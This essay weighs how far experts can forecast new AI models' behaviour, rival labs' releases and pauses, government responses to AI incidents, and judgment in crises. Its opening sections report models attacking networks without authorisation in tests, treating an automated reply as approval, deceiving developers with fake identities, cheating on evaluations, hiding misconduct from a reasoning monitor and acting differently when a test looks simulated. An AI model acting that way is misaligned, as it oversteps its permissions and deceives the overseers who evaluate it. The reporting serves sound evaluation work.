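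Astra's manner could also have misled an experienced observer. It often asked for permission before attacking, which normally looks like caution. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did this. In these tests Astra received an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

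The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In an earlier AISI result, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. With a more explicit restriction, it attacked in 2 of 500. The gap between 12% and the later 29.2% suggests that any single rate is approximate. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

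Part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness, because a model that cannot carry out an attack has a rate of zero even if it tries. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated company network, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But Astra also took other unsanctioned actions more often, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Anyone predicting a new model's behaviour has to judge both its abilities and its inclinations, and either can change without the other.

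Experts who know a developer's earlier models can argue that some traits persist. AISI's study of cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, reported by The Decoder, provides evidence for this. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, cheated in 9.1% and 7.8%. Predicting "no change" from one OpenAI model to the next would have been off by less than 3 percentage points, about the margin of error for the GPT-5.4 figure alone.

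Even this trait looked less stable in METR's tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for its cheating. A developer's past models therefore provide a useful base rate mainly for tests that closely resemble the earlier ones.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way that OpenAI forecasts what a new model will do. The researchers take real, anonymised conversations with earlier models and have the new model write the next response. This tests the model on situations that users actually bring and gives it fewer signs that it is being tested. In trials with GPT-5 models, the method was right 92% of the time about whether problems would become more or less common, The Decoder reports. This is promising, but it should be compared with the naive rule that problems become less common with each new model, which might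 also be right quite often.

For Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It replayed each task up to the final response and used another model to simulate the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. But searching for login credentials became more common, and someone who correctly forecast the overall decrease would have missed that increase.

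The drop from 73 to 34 is too large to plausibly be chance. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct there, so some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI treats the result as an extra signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

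Experience with earlier models is still valuable for deciding what to test. AISI built its September evaluation around misconduct that other models had already committed, and concluded that knowledge of past incidents helps in assessing new models. It also considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown. Experts can turn a remembered incident into a test within days, but for a new kind of failure they have no past incident to work from.

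Experts also have little time to learn how each model behaves. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of November, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Someone who gave the first model 100 requests a day would have made about 8,000 before the second arrived. That is enough to learn how the model usually answers, but the chance of having seen a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests is only about 8%.

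## Can experts forecast what rival laboratories will do?

If a developer pauses when a rival is about to release an equally capable model, it may lose its lead without making the public much safer. Staff considering a pause may therefore have to forecast what a rival will release, how far it has got in private, and whether it would join the pause. They learn quickly whether a forecast about a release was right, but they may never find out what a rival had in private, and people can disagree for months about whether a company really slowed down.

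### Releases and the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and another 16 models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

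The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but this counts every change of top model, and a company's new model often replaces that company's previous leader. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for the 23 days between Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 Pro.

This makes it hard to beat a forecast of "no change." Over those ten months, a daily forecast that the leading company would still lead two weeks later would have been right about 91% of the time. The same forecast about the leading model, made daily from February 2024, would have been right about 73% of the time. An expert who was right 85% of the time would therefore have shown skill at forecasting the leading model but not the leading company.

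Release dates are less regular. The gaps before OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 were 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days. A forecaster who expected each gap to equal the average of the earlier ones would have missed the date of GPT-5.5 by less than four days, but that of GPT-5.4 by more than a month. The same rule would have predicted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks too late, because the gaps between Opus models had been shrinking.

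People who follow a rival laboratory closely may forecast its actions better, since they hear rumours and know who is testing an unreleased model, but published scores for such forecasts are hard to find. Prediction markets take bets on release dates and on which company will top a ranking. An accurate market price would be weak evidence of expert skill, because some bettors may be employees who already know the release date.

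Revisions to an index can also change whether a forecast counts as correct. In June 2026 Epoch AI's index put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. A later version puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.29 points, much less than the uncertainty in either score. A forecast that Anthropic would take the lead that month would have been correct when the scores were first published but wrong under the later version.

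These patterns also come mostly from ordinary months. Nobody could have predicted from OpenAI's earlier release dates that it would shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers may also need to know when open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will have a dangerous ability, because after that, holding back one company's model no longer keeps the ability from the public. Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that open models were four months behind on average. It counted an open model as caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

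Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A developer can use the average as a starting point for planning over a year, but the gap varies too much to predict from the average whether a rival will catch up during a particular six-week pause.

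### What a rival has not released

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in October that the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anyone who judged Anthropic that spring by the models it sold to the general public would have underrated the company. Most of the evidence that would correct such a mistake is inside the rival company. Even METR's long stay inside Anthropic left the company's rate of progress uncertain.

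Even governments with professional intelligence services have made large errors about hidden progress. In July 1948 the director of the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The agency gave the same dates in an estimate of September 20, 1949, although the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on August 29. President Truman announced the test on September 23.

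The analysts had poor information about Soviet uranium supplies and reasoned largely from how long the work should take. They knew that Soviet spies had infiltrated the wartime bomb project, because a clerk who defected in Ottawa in 1945 had exposed one of them. They did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb.

People who knew how to build an atomic bomb could still misjudge how soon a rival would build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had warned in 1944 that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. The first Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. Bush and Conant may have had better judgment than Groves, but one accurate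 forecast is weak evidence of that, because when experts' guesses range from three years to 20, one of them is likely to be close.

A decade later American analysts made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, politicians warned of a "missile gap". In a National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960, analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four.

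American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding a large missile deployment, but much of the country remained unseen, and the flights ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Analysts relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles. Air Force intelligence gave higher figures than the Army and Navy, and the Air Force stood to gain most from an American missile programme. Satellites, rather than better judgment, ended the dispute within about a year of returning their first photographs in August 1960.

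These cases offer no simple way to correct estimates of a rival laboratory's progress. Assuming that the rival is further ahead than it looks would have improved the estimates in 1949 and made them worse in 1960. The missile estimates suggest separating what a rival could do, given its money and computers, from evidence that it has done it. They are also a reason to ask what the person making the estimate stands to gain from it. A researcher who wants to keep training has a motive to believe that a competitor is close behind.

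A rival can surprise people even when it publishes a lot about its work. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model and says it came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

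DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024. In December it published a paper on the underlying model, V3, reporting that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. So specialists had at least two public signs that a cheap and capable reasoning model was coming. But open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, and someone who relied on that precedent would have expected R1 much later. The fall in Nvidia's share price shows that investors were surprised, but it doesn't show what AI researchers had expected.

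### Will a rival slow down too?

Forecasts of strategic choices have even less history to draw on. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. The leading laboratories did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. His example suggests that a leader's public statements may not predict what the company does, but it is only one case.

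Written policies can change too. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival that had planned around the pledge in January would have been wrong about Anthropic's policy within weeks.

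In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually cooperation between governments. Some companies committed to more than others in their replies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Later that month, OpenAI paused training for a second time and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its own security incident and test results prompted these decisions, so they are weak evidence that Amodei's call changed its plans. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both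 continued to release advanced models.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for an industry standards body, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The body would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

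In September, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, later warned against handing society over to AI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His warning did not commit Meta to another delay.

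**xAI.** Musk wrote "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, he did not outline a policy, so there is no promise to compare with what xAI did afterwards. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that Anthropic was a major customer for his data-centre capacity, which also gave him a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei.

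An expert who had forecast on September 11 that most rivals would support such a call would have been right. So would an expert who had forecast that at least one rival would halt some training within three months, because of OpenAI's pause. But a forecast that a rival would halt training in response to the call has not been clearly confirmed. Unless the expert had written down exactly what would count as support or a pause, almost any prediction could have looked correct afterwards.

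Anthropic's own conduct was also hard to predict. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on November 9. Then Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost as long as a typical lead in Epoch AI's index. A rival that had read Anthropic's February policy might well have expected the company not to accept such a delay alone.

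Competitors also can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see when training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its exact length. According to UA.News, smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

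OpenAI has acknowledged the same difficulty. On November 30 it said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). It wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind (Mint, *People must remain in control of future*).

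Without such standards, a forecast about a rival can help to make itself true. Suppose a laboratory gains G from pausing if its rival also pauses, and loses L if it pauses alone. If p is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is worthwhile on average when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If L is three times G, a laboratory will pause only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Two laboratories that each put the chance at 70% will both keep training, although both would have paused if they had been slightly more confident. Each will then see the other training and conclude that even 70% was too optimistic, without learning how its rival would respond to a credible offer.

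### What intelligence analysts get right

Shanteau put intelligence analysts among the poor performers. The best evidence that they can do well comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and most of the forecasts concerned political and security events in the Middle East and Africa over the following months.

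About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not, and these differences accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their main fault was underconfidence, because events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not, as one would expect if they had learned from experience.

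These results call for some caution because Barnes had run the unit, and the scores cover only forecasts whose outcomes were clear enough to judge. The analysts also chose what to forecast, so some of their accuracy may reflect easy questions. They did less well on harder forecasts, though still better than Shanteau's list would suggest. Comparing their forecasts with a rule that always predicts "no change" on the same questions would show more clearly how much skill they added.

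Long-range forecasts about technology have a much worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's *Technology Review* and found that only four had reached $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. It concludes that these predictions were much less accurate than strategic intelligence forecasts and suggests that accountability is one reason. Analysts answer to someone who can check their work, while people seldom question a magazine about a prediction it published a decade ago. But the two groups were also forecasting very different things, and a new product may fail to reach $10 billion in sales even if the technology works.

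The Canadian result does not show that intelligence analysts' methods are sound in general. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's standards of good practice came largely from respected insiders and that nobody has tested them systematically. Some recommended techniques may make analysis worse.

Shanteau's classification looks too broad for intelligence analysts. The Canadian analysts were judging human behaviour, which he associated with poor performance, but they still did well, probably because they worked on one region for years and made many forecasts that soon proved right or wrong. The analysts who estimated Soviet bombs and missiles were instead judging hidden programmes with few precedents, and for years they could not learn whether their estimates were right.

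A laboratory could give its own staff conditions closer to the Canadian unit's, for example by asking them every month for the probability that Google will release a model above a certain score by a certain date, and recording the results. Predicting whether Google would delay that release if asked is much harder, and the laboratory should not put much trust in someone's answer just because they have predicted release dates well.

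## Can leaders anticipate how governments will react?

Leaders who are about to disclose an incident or delay a release will want to know whether the government will subpoena their laboratory's records, restrict its exports or leave it alone. Psychologists have scored tens of thousands of political forecasts, and the two best-known studies seem to conflict on whether anyone can forecast politics well.

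### Two studies of political forecasting

Philip Tetlock reported the first study in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. It ran for almost 20 years (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*) and collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same (Cato Unbound, *About this Issue*).

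Tetlock also found that experts were about as accurate as "dilettantes", specialists in other subjects who knew the one they were forecasting mainly from the news. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did much worse, so some knowledge helped, but years of specialising added little more. Experts with a strong need for definite answers were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field.

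The second study was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Competing research teams forecast events such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. A simple form of the scoring rule, called the Brier score, is:

score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

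The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. Its best combined forecasts, made daily, were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These "superforecasters" did not fall back towards the average the next year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone.

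Better ways of combining forecasts contributed more, about 35% over a plain average. One technique makes the average more extreme:

combined forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

If the average forecast p is 70% and a is 2, the combined forecast is 84%. It is higher than the average because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. When people with different evidence all lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone.

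The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

| | Tetlock's first study | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the outcome | Often several years | Usually a month to a year |
| Questions | Which of three broad outcomes would occur | Whether a precisely defined event would occur by a date |
| Scoring | Anonymous, with no public winners | Continual, in an open competition |
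| Main result | Accuracy of the average expert | Accuracy of many combined forecasts from selected, trained people |

The question "How will Washington respond to our incident?" is vaguer than any in the tournament. "Will the Federal Trade Commission send us a subpoena by October 31?" is much closer to what forecasters can answer well. Even with a question that specific, a leader who asks the head of government relations for an immediate reaction gets one person's first guess, without the training, discussion or averaging that produced the project's results. The 86.2% also covers every day a question was open, including the last ones, when the answer may have been nearly certain.

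### Dates in the law and decisions by officials

Some steps in AI policy follow a public timetable that anyone can look up, such as the date a statute takes effect or a governor's deadline for signing bills. Other steps depend on what an official chooses to do after a shock, and forecasting that choice requires knowing the official and the pressures on them.

A single event can have both predictable and unpredictable parts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had until September 30, 2026 to act on the bills the legislature had passed. That day he signed 13 AI bills, including one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He vetoed others, including a limit on replacing mental health workers with AI. An observer could have known the deadline a year ahead, but not whether he would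 sign each bill. In recent years Newsom had vetoed fewer than a fifth of the bills that reached him, so an expert would have needed to predict more accurately than someone who always guessed he would sign.

The European Union's AI Act is a harder test because its deadline moved. Most of the law's duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there would be no pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review reported that the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. It moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

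Someone who relied in July 2025 on the statute and the spokesman's denial would have failed to predict the delay, although the technical standards that companies needed to comply were already late. After November the delay was much easier to forecast, because only the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve it, and the main doubt was whether they would finish in time. Once the Commission had used its discretion to change its mind, the rest was a procedure with visible stages. A forecaster who expected only looser rules would have missed the bans on AI-generated intimate imagery that the same amendment added.

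Other start dates have proved unreliable. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Utah postponed a law on moving personal data between social media services until July 2027. These laws attracted attention because they changed, so they don't show how often start dates move. But they suggest that anyone planning around a contested new law should ask who could change its start date and whether any of them have started trying.

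### Washington from September to December 2026

By mid-September 2026, an observer trying to predict the White House's response to the summer's incidents had several months of cues. In May the White House drafted an order for voluntary federal review of new models before their release, then postponed it (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July officials were discussing voluntary safety standards with the leading companies. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), officials were also considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body. Most of these signs pointed to voluntary measures, with a smaller chance of something firmer.

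President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". By September 14 he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying that it needed only a strong and smart president, Axios reported. About two weeks later, on September 29, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee review the results, Lau and colleagues report in their September roundup. No law enforces the accord. An observer could have predicted that from Trump's earlier remarks, but might also have wrongly concluded from them that the government would do nothing.

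Trump's intentions towards China were harder to predict. On September 25, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. Governments prepare summits in advance and usually want something to announce, so it was reasonable to expect some kind of agreement. But on September 29 Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, so anyone who had taken the announcement as a sign of close cooperation had to reconsider.

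The new government post was more predictable because Trump had promised it. On September 19 he wrote that he would create an "AI Force" and soon appoint someone to oversee AI policy. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force. Few people could have predicted from the cues that he would choose Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

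For the rest of October, the rule "expect something voluntary" worked fairly well for safety policy, where three government bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. It did not predict enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission, which had confirmed its investigation at the end of September, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A forecaster who treated the government as one actor with one attitude would probably have missed both the FTC's actions and the chip rule.

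Knowing Washington well also did little to help leaders anticipate how other governments would react. In September, 20 governments and the European Union adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

At a meeting on December 3, the task force and the companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates. The companies are to hire external auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, while their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Observers now have a timetable, but the companies' commitments are voluntary, which makes them much easier to postpone than the legal duties the EU postponed.

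### Forecasts made in advance

Cues for all this are easy to find once the outcomes are known. Forecasts recorded beforehand would be better evidence, but few people seem to have published probabilities for the White House's decisions on AI. The nearest substitutes are prediction markets on other political events.

Prediction markets did well on the congressional elections of November 3. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets had a great election night* that traders correctly favoured Democrats to win both chambers. An election has a fixed date, many polls and a long history of similar cases. By contrast, the next Cabinet-level departure depends largely on the president's wishes. On November 6 Polymarket's odds had Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as the most likely to leave next, followed by Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. By the end of the month Wiles had left and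 Hegseth was still in office.

One departure is weak evidence about the quality of the odds, since second favourites often win. But prices of this kind also had much less information behind them. In a related market on how many officials would leave by the end of the year, traders had bet only $23,000 in total, and small trades moved the prices sharply, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Cabinet Exodus Predicted by New Year’s*. A leader who wanted a market price for the president's reaction to an AI incident would probably find a market with as little trading as this one, if one existed at all.

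Anthropic warned in its prospectus of October 26 that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. News of the demands for its executives' testimony came out the same day. The warning is weak evidence of foresight, because "disproportionate" is vague, the company had already received a subpoena, and it may have known about the new demands.

Even the people making a decision sometimes cannot predict it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on November 12, after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On November 17 the board said that it did not intend to bring him back. By November 23 it had reinstated him because President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors to (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The directors presumably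 meant what they said on November 17, but they had not anticipated pressure from the president.

### How OpenAI's board misjudged its own staff

Leaders can misjudge the reactions of even their own employees and investors, who are much closer to them than governments are. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

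The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the directors had thought removing Altman would ease problems within management and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI. He said he had not expected staff to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Sutskever was recalling his expectations two years after the dismissal, and had since publicly regretted the decision, but his account agrees with WilmerHale's.

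Years of working with many of these people had given him constant feedback on their research and probably on their everyday opinions of Altman, but none on how they would react to Altman's sudden removal. Most employees usually stay when a board replaces a chief executive, so as a base rate it was reasonable for the directors to expect the same. But OpenAI differed from most companies in ways they could have checked. Its employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a partner with enough money to hire all of them had strong reasons to keep the team together.

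Helen Toner, another director, has since said that they kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would undermine it. Secrecy also prevented them from asking employees or Microsoft how they would respond. A laboratory deciding whether to disclose an incident has a similar problem, since it can hardly ask officials how they would react without revealing the incident. When a laboratory can risk asking, that is better than guessing. OpenAI, for example, told the administration in advance about its plan to delay Astra. But officials can only say what they intend that day, as the companies that asked the European Commission for a delay in 2025 discovered.

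### What officials and lobbyists know

Experienced legislative staff and lobbyists have better conditions for learning than Tetlock's experts did. They follow many bills each year, deal with the same legislators repeatedly and find out within weeks or months whether a bill passed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). That gives them many cases to learn from, but a forecaster would have had to be right more than 88% of the time to do better than someone who predicted that every bill would fail.

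Insiders can show skill where this rule or the public record is misleading. A Utah bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans cleared a House committee unanimously in early 2026. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Someone who knew about the letter and how the Senate's leaders felt about the White House could have made a much better forecast than someone counting committee votes. Similarly, someone with long experience in Congress might have predicted that incoming committee chairs would resist a special panel on AI, since it would take work away from their committees. Semafor reported in November that some were resisting it.

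The feedback shows clearly whether a bill passed, but less clearly why. A lobbyist who fought the Utah bill might credit his own meetings for its defeat and expect the same approach to work next time. Public defeats are also a poor measure of judgment, because lobbyists make many requests that they expect to fail. When the trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI law in May 2026, he had already decided not to or soon did, but the group may have expected that.

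Policy staff can still misjudge people they deal with regularly. In October 2026 Anthropic privately gave a few congressional offices a draft AI safety bill. After Politico obtained the draft, safety advocates attacked it as weaker than a bipartisan bill already in the House. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team responded that the company would revise the draft's language on state laws and reconsider its risk thresholds. Such a quick concession suggests the company had expected less criticism, though it may have foreseen the reaction and accepted it as part of negotiating.

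An insider's knowledge is often about particular people, and it loses value when they leave. Trump had arranged for the Super Intelligence Force to report to him and to Wiles, so anyone who knew her well had a useful source on its plans until she left less than two months later. In January 2027 Democrats will take over the committees of both chambers, and many legislators will have powers that lobbyists have never seen them use. An experienced lobbyist can probably still tell a laboratory how a hearing works, which chair will want to hold it and how soon. But a good record of predicting committee votes is little reason to trust the lobbyist's prediction of how the president will respond to the first serious incident after the takeover.

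## Do judgments that are reliable in ordinary work stay reliable in a crisis?

Experts build their records mostly in ordinary work, where they see many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right. Even if experts deserve trust task by task, these records may be worth little in a crisis. A responder may have sorted thousands of security alerts well in quiet months, but if the same alert means something else during a break-in, sorting alerts has become a different task. Even a calm expert would have this problem, because the cues would no longer predict the same outcomes.

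### When faults become more common

Suppose an automatic alarm catches 90% of faulty training runs and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. What an alarm means also depends on b, the share of all runs that are faulty:

chance that a flagged run is faulty = 0.90 × b / (0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

In an ordinary month, 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty, or 1%. The alarm catches 9 of them and also flags about 50 of the 990 healthy runs, so about 15% of flagged runs are faulty (9 of 59). Then engineers make a hurried change to the training software, and 30% of runs become faulty. The alarm now catches 270 of 300 faulty runs and flags 35 of 700 healthy ones, so about 89% of flagged runs are faulty (270 of 305).

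The alarm works as before, and individual alarms look the same. But a responder who has learned to expect more than five in six alarms to be false will tend to dismiss them, even though they are now usually right. The chance that a run without an alarm is faulty has also risen, from 0.1% to about 4%.

Hospital alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have a similar record. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* analysed nearly 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model it evaluated flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and about 12% of those without it, or about six false alerts for every true one. If 30% of stays involved sepsis and the model's error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of its alerts would be right.

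A shift in the base rate is the easiest change to correct for, because anyone who can estimate the new base rate, b, can put it into the formula. But this correction takes deliberate calculation, and an expert's immediate sense of what an alarm means will still reflect the old rate.

### When the cue itself changes

Now suppose that 30% of runs are faulty but the alarm also wrongly flags 40% of healthy runs instead of 5%. It still catches 270 faulty runs but now flags 280 healthy ones, so the share of flagged runs that are faulty falls from 89% to 49% (270 of 550). The alarm used to be 18 times as likely to go off on a faulty run as on a healthy one (0.90 / 0.05), and now it is only 2.25 times as likely (0.90 / 0.40).

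A new training method could raise the false-alarm rate by making healthy runs more erratic. The responder then needs the new false-alarm rate as well as an updated base rate, b, and can estimate the false-alarm rate only from cases in the crisis.

A medical test's error rates can vary a good deal between groups of patients, although introductory guides to medical statistics, such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, advise readers to treat them as stable. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, but among people with higher blood pressure it was only 3.8 times as likely.

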